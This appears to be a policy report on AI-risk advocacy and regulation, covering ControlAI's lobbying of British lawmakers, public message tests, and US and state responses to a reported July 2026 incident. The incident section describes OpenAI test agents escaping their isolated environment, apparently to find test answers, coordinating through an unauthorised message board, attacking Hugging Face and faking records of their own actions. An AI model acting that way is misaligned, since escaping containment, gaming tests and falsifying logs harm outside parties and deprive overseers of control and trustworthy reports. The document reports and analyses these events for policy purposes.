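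That distinction may be hard to maintain in an AI company, where a scientific finding can improve the next product within weeks. Part of Pistillo's case also depends on the developer using the system "in the Union", or on European staff using it or its output, and a company might avoid meeting this condition by keeping the system in California. SB 53 is the weaker law, but it addresses the danger of recursive self-improvement more clearly because it expressly covers internal use.

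The Commission's leverage comes from its control over access to European customers. It can make a developer choose between better safeguards and losing a large market, but it cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere. Opponents of the Act argue that companies may launch later in Europe or not at all, which would deprive Europeans of useful products, including tools for defending their own networks, without making the models safer. No one yet knows how far companies would go to keep their European customers, because the Commission has not fined anyone or withdrawn a model under these rules.

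The Commission can end the proceedings without a fine by accepting commitments from a company and making them binding. A commitment to isolate test environments properly, with outside checks, might reduce the danger more than a fine would. It may also be easier to defend in Washington, because Trump has repeatedly accused the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both companies in this case are American.

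## How plainly to warn lawmakers and voters

Before a legislature gives officials powers like the European Commission's, someone has to convince its members that the danger is real. Advocates who fear that AI could kill everyone disagree about how much of that fear to mention. Some lead with it, while others talk about cyberattacks, jobs or children because they expect listeners to dismiss extinction as science fiction and ignore whoever raises it.

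### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, opens its case with the risk of extinction. It follows Gabriel Alfour's "Direct Institutional Plan", in which staff try to meet everyone who matters in a democracy, explain the danger and ask each person to take a public position. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that think tanks care too much about looking respectable, because they act as if policymakers were unconvinced when most have never heard of the danger.

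In autumn 2024 ControlAI's staff began writing to British parliamentarians, with no contacts in Parliament. At each meeting they explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then ask the parliamentarian to support a short public statement. Supporters agree that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. García Martínez, who leads the briefings, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when the team first showed the text to a number of MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", a prediction García Martínez sometimes believed.

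By May 2025 ControlAI had met 84 parliamentarians, and about a third of them supported its campaign. The number of supporters passed 100 that December and included a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters after more than 160 meetings, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

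Nearly half of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their briefing signed up afterwards. This fits Alfour's view that many had never heard the argument. But the rest heard it and did not sign, and politicians who agree to meet a stranger about AI are probably more receptive than their colleagues.

García Martínez reports that sign-ups became easier after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues, and that the message was spreading faster and faster. The totals fit this description only until December 2025. The campaign gained about ten supporters a month between May and December, then about five a month over the next five months. Perhaps the staff had turned from recruitment to legislation, or the most willing parliamentarians had already signed.

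The wording may also have made signing easier than the staffers expected. Supporters do not have to give their own estimate of the risk, since the sentence about extinction only reports what eminent people have said. The demand for binding regulation repeats a promise in Labour's 2024 manifesto and falls short of the international ban ControlAI wants. García Martínez explains that the team moved on to arguing for a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. ControlAI was therefore blunt about the danger from the first meeting but introduced its remedy in stages.

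ControlAI has very few staff briefing lawmakers abroad. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers worldwide and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026). In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress in about nine months. In Canada, one person met 100 lawmakers in a similar period, and ControlAI has one staff member in Germany. These counts of meetings are weak evidence of how many people changed their minds, and they come from an organisation that was looking for donors.

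ControlAI takes credit for a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included Miotti, Connor Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's American work, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. All four want to stop the development of superintelligence. These names come from Miotti's incomplete list, which does not show whether the legislators also heard from sceptics. ControlAI asks for more in Canada than in Britain. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canadian lawmakers calls for an international prohibition with verification, and the MP Martin Champoux signed it for all the Bloc Québécois's MPs.

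### How fast the British campaign grew

lgonza and the co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, most of which also asked politicians to commit themselves publicly. They chose well-known and fairly successful ones, and looked at how many people signed, how long it took, how many staff each campaign had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British history, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

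Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclosed this, and also that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. The table shows four of the campaigns, with monthly rates calculated from their figures.

| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | Lawmakers | Months | Lawmakers per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
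| ControlAI, from 2024 | Statement on extinction risk and binding regulation | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | About 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | A climate and nature bill | 246 | About 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, from 2005 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI's rank among these campaigns depends heavily on whether one counts all lawmakers or only MPs. It recruited lawmakers about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it recruited MPs at the same rate, and the People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI. MPs are arguably the best measure, since peers never face voters and members of the devolved legislatures cannot vote on bills at Westminster. However, most politicians had never considered ControlAI's subject when it started, whereas 61% of the public already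 wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge started, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

The campaigns also asked for different things. Signing a parliamentary motion requires almost nothing of an MP, so the Big Ask's 412 signatures are less impressive than they look. lgonza and the co-writer rate ControlAI's statement as a high commitment. That seems right for a politician who fears ridicule, but too high for Labour members, whose party had already promised the regulation.

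### What the signatures changed in law

By autumn 2026 the British campaign had changed what Parliament discussed but not any law. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, once specifically about an international moratorium. The following month the Labour peer Hunt made the case for one in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

On 18 March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have had to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.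 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar last-resort power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely pass without government support. The number of lawmakers backing the ban was not far below the 93 Westminster supporters that the milder statement had in May.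 Asking openly for a ban does not seem to have driven most supporters away, though the two groups may not be the same people and the Hugging Face break-in happened in between.

ControlAI has spent most of its effort on people who do not control the government's programme. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-writer counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others 8.7 to one. lgonza and the co-writer accept that ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office. But a hundred backbenchers can ask questions and propose amendments for years without ministers having to agree to anything.

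Signatories can also disagree about what should follow without their signatures showing it. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, because the country depends on American and Chinese models. These aims are compatible, but a government could pursue the second and ignore the first. Britain's dependence also limits what the shutdown power could do about catastrophic risk, since it might stop a dangerous system running in a British data centre but not one in California.

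### What moves the public

The Big Ask has the clearest legislative result of the campaigns compared. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. More than 100 organisations backed the campaign, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-writer credit with winning five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If AI campaigners need public pressure on the scale of the Big Ask, extinction may be a poor subject to start with.

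Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas in an ordinary survey they can call every message important.

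Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children came second and did about equally well however the researchers phrased them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

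Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond more to things they can connect with their own lives. Each effect has support in other fields, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that these effects explain reactions to AI. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI through everyday concerns, so the result suits their strategy.

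A more basic limitation is that the test ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Participants also didn't have to do anything beyond choosing. Focus groups suggested that this matters particularly for the jobs theme, since people worried about their work but rarely saw it as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

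A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. The two studies had different results for how well job losses mobilise people, perhaps because the countries or methods differed, but extinction did worst in both.

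Some critics of extinction warnings worry instead that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. People in both countries remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

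This is good evidence that worrying about one risk does not make readers worry less about another, at least over the length of a survey. The same may not be true of institutions, because a parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on biased hiring software. The results are also compatible with those of the message tests, since a warning can make people more concerned without making them act.

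### Different messages for legislators and voters

A parliamentarian who agrees to a briefing may spend half an hour on the subject and can question the people giving it. Preparing for unlikely disasters is part of a parliamentarian's job, and they can act immediately, for example by asking a minister a question. Even so, the size of the threat can discourage them. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say that they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now suggests practical steps much earlier in the conversation, but a voter who sees a line of text on a phone doesn't get that help.

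The two tasks also need different numbers of people. ControlAI can make progress by convincing a hundred legislators, even if its message would bore the average citizen, while a mass campaign needs hundreds of thousands of people to take a small step. Even then, the average response to a message can be misleading. If talk of extinction did not move 98% of voters but turned the other 2% into committed volunteers, a movement might do better with it than with a message that everybody mildly liked. Neither message test was designed to find such people.

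A campaign could therefore warn legislators about extinction and talk to voters about jobs, but legislators respond to what voters ask for. If an MP's constituents write about chatbots that befriend children, the MP will probably support a law about those chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such laws will introduce testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They accept that governments might instead stop at age limits or parental controls.

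Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has grown in this way. It owed much to parents whose children had died after seeing harmful material online, and ministers have since extended it, including to AI chatbots. But every extension has dealt with harm to users or to people whose images users abuse. Checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals little about whether a model would deceive its evaluators or help to design a pathogen, so somebody would still have to argue separately for tests of those risks.

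### The accusation of lying

Alfour's impatience with respectable think tanks goes back several years. In October 2023, he and Connor Leahy, his co-founder at the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour 2023), which accused much of the AI safety field of dishonesty. It criticised people who thought progress towards human-level AI should stop but considered a stop politically impossible, and so campaigned for something milder without mentioning what they believed. The essay argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive.

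They also thought keeping quiet was bad strategy, because each person who does so makes those who speak up look more extreme. Their example was responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises to add safeguards, or to pause, as its models become more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used these policies to portray a moratorium as extreme. Leahy and Alfour then kept hearing that most safety experts saw an acceptable way to continue. ControlAI later had a similar problem with parliamentarians. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win because each took a position that almost nobody else had taken.

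MIRI took a similar approach in 2024, when it published a communications strategy with the stated goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It favoured bluntness, partly because it believed that audiences are used to political performance and can tell when somebody is trying to manipulate them.

Some of the people whom Leahy and Alfour criticised replied that they had hidden nothing. Paul Christiano, whose organisation had helped to develop responsible scaling policies, wrote that he often said slower development would reduce the risk, though he usually added that it would be costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt denied that people like him believed what the essay attributed to them. He gave these rough estimates of the chance of catastrophe:

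- 35% overall;
- 25% if an executive order paused the training of larger models in 2024;
- 5% if a good regulatory agency enforced something like responsible scaling policies;
- 3% if all major countries paused AI progress, including the manufacture of chips, for at least ten years.

Someone with these views who campaigns for a regulator isn't hiding a preference for a simple pause, because they think a regulator would be much better. "Stop AI" also leaves a lot open, since the second and fourth options are both pauses but differ by 22 percentage points. Another commenter would have pressed a magic button to halt progress for 50 years, but did not want to campaign for a pause for fear that governments would enact a bad one. Leahy and Alfour's charge therefore applies only to people who privately favour a halt that could actually happen and let others think they do not.

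The critics had made mistakes too. ControlAI, then a new campaign against responsible scaling policies, was candid about the danger as it saw it, but its website and social media account did not at first reveal who was behind them. It hired a truck to circle Parliament Square playing a video of Christiano estimating a 50% chance of doom. After people complained, the website named Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. Another critic of the campaign noticed that it had overstated Amodei's view on social media. ControlAI said he put the chance of human extinction at one in four, but he had given 10 to 25% as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

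### The case for careful speech in Washington

The essay prompted a more sympathetic discussion between habryka and OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture and once agreed with its view, but she became more tolerant of careful speech after moving to Washington. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously for mentioning extinction, and staffers had told her the subject would be poorly received.

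OliviaJ was also often tempted for a practical reason to mention extinction briefly and move on. It takes a long time to explain how an AI system might seize power, and longer to explain how a particular audit rule would help prevent it. The adviser can justify the same rule in fewer steps by citing biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the adviser really does fear.

Advocates often tell officials that AI has great potential and great risks and that policy should balance the two. They may mean all of it, but they do not sound like people who think everyone might die. An official could reasonably conclude that the matter is important but not urgent.

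Another reason for caution is that a clumsy advocate can make colleagues' work harder. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay, who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants, found that almost all of them worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". If an inexperienced advocate pitches a licensing scheme to a staffer and does it badly, the staffer may dismiss the same idea when a competent organisation brings it six months later. The commenter thought this effect was real, but the fear of it also discourages people from speaking frankly, so the range of respectable opinion never widens.

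habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, accepted that advocates cannot explain everything in every meeting. He objected much more to people who hid their connections. Some AI policy staff in Washington came from the effective altruism movement and asked friends not to mention it. The movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed an enormous fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX while lobbying for rules that would have helped his company. habryka argued that after this the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom, and that politicians who discovered a hidden network later would react much more harshly than if its members had been open. OliviaJ thought advocates could leave the connection unmentioned, provided they answered honestly when asked and did not ask others to play it down.

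ControlAI's results are the best evidence that advocates overestimate the risks of speaking plainly. Insiders had predicted that nobody would sign, and 125 politicians did. But they were all British, and most signed in 2025 or later, when extinction warnings from Nobel laureates were already well known. The evidence from Washington consists mostly of anecdotes on one side and counts of meetings on the other. ControlAI could learn more by randomly sending legislators invitations that mention either extinction or only national security, then comparing how many in each group agree to meet and later sign.

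### Where emphasis becomes misleading

Nobody can mention everything they believe. One commenter pointed out that not telling people about a weekly iron supplement leaves them with a false belief, yet nobody would call it lying. Greenblatt gave a more political example, that a campaigner for fewer nuclear weapons does not have to add that world peace would be better still. Speakers mislead when they leave out a belief that would change a decision their listeners have to make.

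Suppose an adviser thinks, to use invented figures, that there is a 3% chance that AI helps someone commit a massacre with a biological weapon and a 20% chance that AI takes over. The adviser recommends audits and sincerely gives the biological risk as the reason. A legislator who later learned about the 20% would still want the audits. But if the adviser also lets the legislator think that audits would deal with most of the danger, the adviser is misleading the legislator about how much remains to be done. The director of the invented Lakeside Alliance went further by arguing from consumer confidence, which was never the director's reason.

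Some advocates use a rule of thumb called the onion test. Speakers may put their most unusual beliefs in an inner layer, but anyone who reaches that layer should not be surprised by it. A campaign about jobs could pass this test if its organisers care about jobs and their website explains that they also fear extinction. It would fail if petitioners learned only afterwards that the organisers wanted to ban a technology. Some political committees funded by AI interests go further and run election advertisements that never mention AI.

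People have less room to choose what to emphasize when they are asked a direct question. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, what risk human-level AI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he did not know and called the question really difficult, then recommended outside testing and controls on computing power. habryka considered this evasive, given what he understood Matheny to believe. Another commenter was also disappointed but thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Matheny's answer may well have been true, since a person can be very worried and still have no idea of the probability. But he could have told the senators how worried he was without giving a number.

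Candour also helps people who think the fear of extinction is unfounded, because they can rebut an argument only if someone makes it openly. But a frank speaker can still be wrong, so a legislator who hears a sincere estimate of a 20% risk should ask where it came from.

The director of one think tank has described a case that is harder to judge. About ten civil society organisations that privately take catastrophic risk seriously made a joint submission to an international consultation. The text referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. Its drafters wanted to start a discussion, and feared that officials who disagreed with any particular risk would ignore the rest. The think tank spent two weeks deciding whether to sign and pressed the others to name the risks. It eventually refused and sent its own submission, which named them.

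The director regrets having once removed a page about risks from the think tank's own website, but still called the others thoughtful people making a defensible bet. Most of them had publicly signed an earlier call for international limits on AI, so an official who looked them up could have learned what worried them. They had not hidden their beliefs in the way Leahy and Alfour condemned. But an official who read only the submission would not have known which risks the ten organisations considered unacceptable, and could have agreed with all of it without agreeing to prevent anything.

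## The Hugging Face break-in and the political response

In July 2026, people who warn legislators about losing control of AI gained a real case to cite. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It ran the models as agents, which act on their own over many steps, and confined them to an isolated environment. Without any human telling them to, the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

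METR, which evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research published an outside review on 26 August. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some also faked records of their own actions, though on a small scale. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the review covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the failure.

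Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI was counting losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

### An incident too small to report

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported. Yet California, the only state with a frontier AI law in force at the time, did not require the company to report it. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" in the law, SB 53, according to Mission Local.

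If an AI agent disabled a hospital group's billing systems and did $900 million of damage but hurt nobody, SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophe, because the damage would be below the law's $1 billion threshold. The developer might not have to report it as a "critical safety incident" either, since most kinds of incident on the law's list require injury, death or a catastrophe.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met that condition, because it hurt nobody and cost little. But the condition is about risk, and an almost harmless event can reveal a large risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered looks like fair evidence of one. The condition is also a problem because the company must judge the risk before it reports anything,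 although the purpose of a report is to help officials judge it.

Other reporting duties may still apply:

- Large developers' regular summaries of internal risk under SB 53 could mention such an incident months later.
- The EU's AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents, if the Act covers the test at all.
- Data-breach laws make a hacked company tell people when somebody has taken their personal information. Here that duty would fall on Hugging Face, the victim.

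KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that no comparable law requires AI developers to tell the public when a model escapes. The New York and Illinois laws will not require this either when they take effect, because both states copied California's definition of a critical incident.

OpenAI later asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for attacks on outsiders during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would directly address the July failure. It would also make OpenAI's competitors take on work that OpenAI expected to do anyway, since it had already promised to strengthen its own safeguards.

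### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), tried to explain why governments take up some problems and leave others alone for decades. He described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue over them, often for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream gives advocates a chance to join all three, and it usually closes quickly. People Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem comes along.

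Thomas Birkland studied such shocks, which he calls focusing events, in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that harm an identifiable place or group, or reveal that one could suffer greater harm. Policymakers and the public learn of them at about the same time.

The break-in only partly fits this definition. It mattered almost entirely because of the greater harm it suggested was possible, and the news came out in pieces between July and November. Unlike an earthquake or an oil spill, an AI accident can go unseen by the public. Hugging Face noticed this intrusion itself, but an AI company can often keep an accident in its own tests private, and then there is no focusing event. A movement that relies on shocks to open policy windows therefore has a particular interest in strong reporting laws.

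### What was ready and what was improvised

The table covers the main American responses up to early December 2026.

| Date | Response | Status | Binding change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November | None |
| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced, but not introduced by mid-September | None |
| 9 September | California's laws on AI auditors | Signed | New rules for auditors, but no duty on developers to hire one |
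| 15 September | Letter from ten House members seeking faster votes | House left for recess that week | None |
| 14 October | Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Pending | None so far |
| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission confirms an inquiry | Continuing | Companies must answer subpoenas, but no new rule on AI development |
| November | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Formed | None |
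| 16 November | California's suit against OpenAI | Pending | None so far |

As Kingdon's theory predicts, the first proposals after the shock were ones that somebody had already written. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced anything. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill introduced the same day, had been "a long time in the making", according to its Republican author in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*.

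The Kill Switch Act would require companies with large, commercially successful AI systems to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut the systems down. After an incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The damage threshold for an incident is $100 million, a tenth of California's, so the hypothetical attack on the hospital group would count. Some incidents would count without any damage, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor. The public might learn little about incidents, because the bill exempts companies' non-public reports from freedom of information laws.

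However, the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that this wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill gives no such definition for "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the bill would cover such an incident. The sponsors were able to act within two days because they had a draft ready, but the draft may not cover the incident that drew attention to it.

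The Stop Rogue AI Act was more improvised. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited the break-in when they announced the bill seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. According to WLRN, it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents.

Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders on 15 September. They complained that OpenAI had been unaware of the hack for roughly a week, said that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to make public, and asked for immediate action, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House instead began its pre-election recess a day early, although 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel it, as Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026) reports.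 Johnson had said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

Some of the bills the ten members wanted had little to do with escaped agents. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists one on disclosing training data and another on AI's environmental impact. Their supporters had wanted both long before July, and Kingdon expects people to attach existing proposals to new problems in this way. Many other bills were ready too. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

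On 8 September, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills, and Governor Newsom signed two of them the next day, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. Legislators had introduced both in 2025. The two laws create a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That headline is misleading, because the laws do not require any developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Auditors must register from 2029, though Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

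AI Central, which is sceptical of the whole response, traces that week's activity to the break-in and argues that the proposed remedies ignore its cause. It argues that audits and a general duty of care would not make anyone build a better-isolated test environment, and that large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. The point about cost is reasonable, but the claim about test environments is too sweeping, since OpenAI's own proposal for SB 53 concerns testing and a competent auditor could look at test environments. The break-in was also probably not the only cause of the activity, because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in the same week.

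By September, Congress had a visible problem and several finished draft bills, but the president called the danger a hoax and the Speaker controlled which bills reached the floor. The November elections changed the politics more than the break-in had. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if all are present, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

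A narrow bill might avoid that fight. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in October the Republican Brett Guthrie backed a kill switch but rejected any slowdown, and hoped to pass legislation before the new Congress meets. Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced.

The new caucus may matter more after the next incident than after this one. Two Democrats and a Republican lead its more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that it will use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what went wrong and advise Congress. It cannot compel a company to answer questions, so it will need either the company's cooperation or the help of a committee with subpoena power.

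### Lawsuits under older laws

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, without waiting for a legislature to act (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Seven are Republicans, and most of their complaints concern children and misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety.

The suits also cite the rogue agents. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that only some, such as Arkansas's, ask a court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. Florida, which had sued earlier, has requested an injunction against developing new models without further guardrails, according to dpa-AFX's *Acht US-Bundesstaaten verklagen OpenAI*. If a judge granted the injunction, a single state court would have imposed a conditional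 pause on one of the world's leading developers. OpenAI would almost certainly appeal, and its competitors could continue developing new models.

These cases combine everyday harms with catastrophic ones, as some campaigners recommend. One filing moves from lost loved ones to cyberattacks to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The combination attracts officials who might not sue over loss of control alone, but a settlement about children's accounts could end a case without changing how OpenAI tests its models.

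California's suit of 16 November focuses on the testing. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. If a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court order to change its testing or give up profits would matter far more. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

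The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Like part of California's case, this kind of inquiry depends heavily on whether a company misled people. A developer that promised nothing about safety would be harder to pursue, so consumer-protection laws, like SB 53, give companies a reason to promise less. California's public nuisance claim doesn't have this weakness because it concerns the danger itself.

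### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

Americans have previously rewritten a safety law after a shock. In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

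The federal drug law of 1906 did not require such a test. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because the label called it an elixir, which implied it contained alcohol when it did not. California's lawyers are in a similar position when they use a law on unfair business practices against a company whose agents broke into another firm.

Advocates already had a bill to replace the 1906 law, but it had repeatedly stalled in Congress since 1933. Congress passed it after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the poisonings became known. Because of the elixir, legislators had added what became the act's best-known and most important rule, which required manufacturers to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

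By that timetable, it is too early to call the response to Hugging Face a failure. Less than five months had passed by early December 2026, and Congress had not passed the new law by that point after the elixir either. But the comparison is discouraging in other ways. The elixir had more than 100 identifiable victims, whose families wrote to the president, while the break-in killed nobody. Trump also opposes a new law, unlike Roosevelt. Chemists in 1937 could test whether a liquid was poisonous, but no equally trusted test exists for whether an AI system will escape control. And a rule on new products would not have prevented the July incident, because it happened before the release of the most capable model involved.

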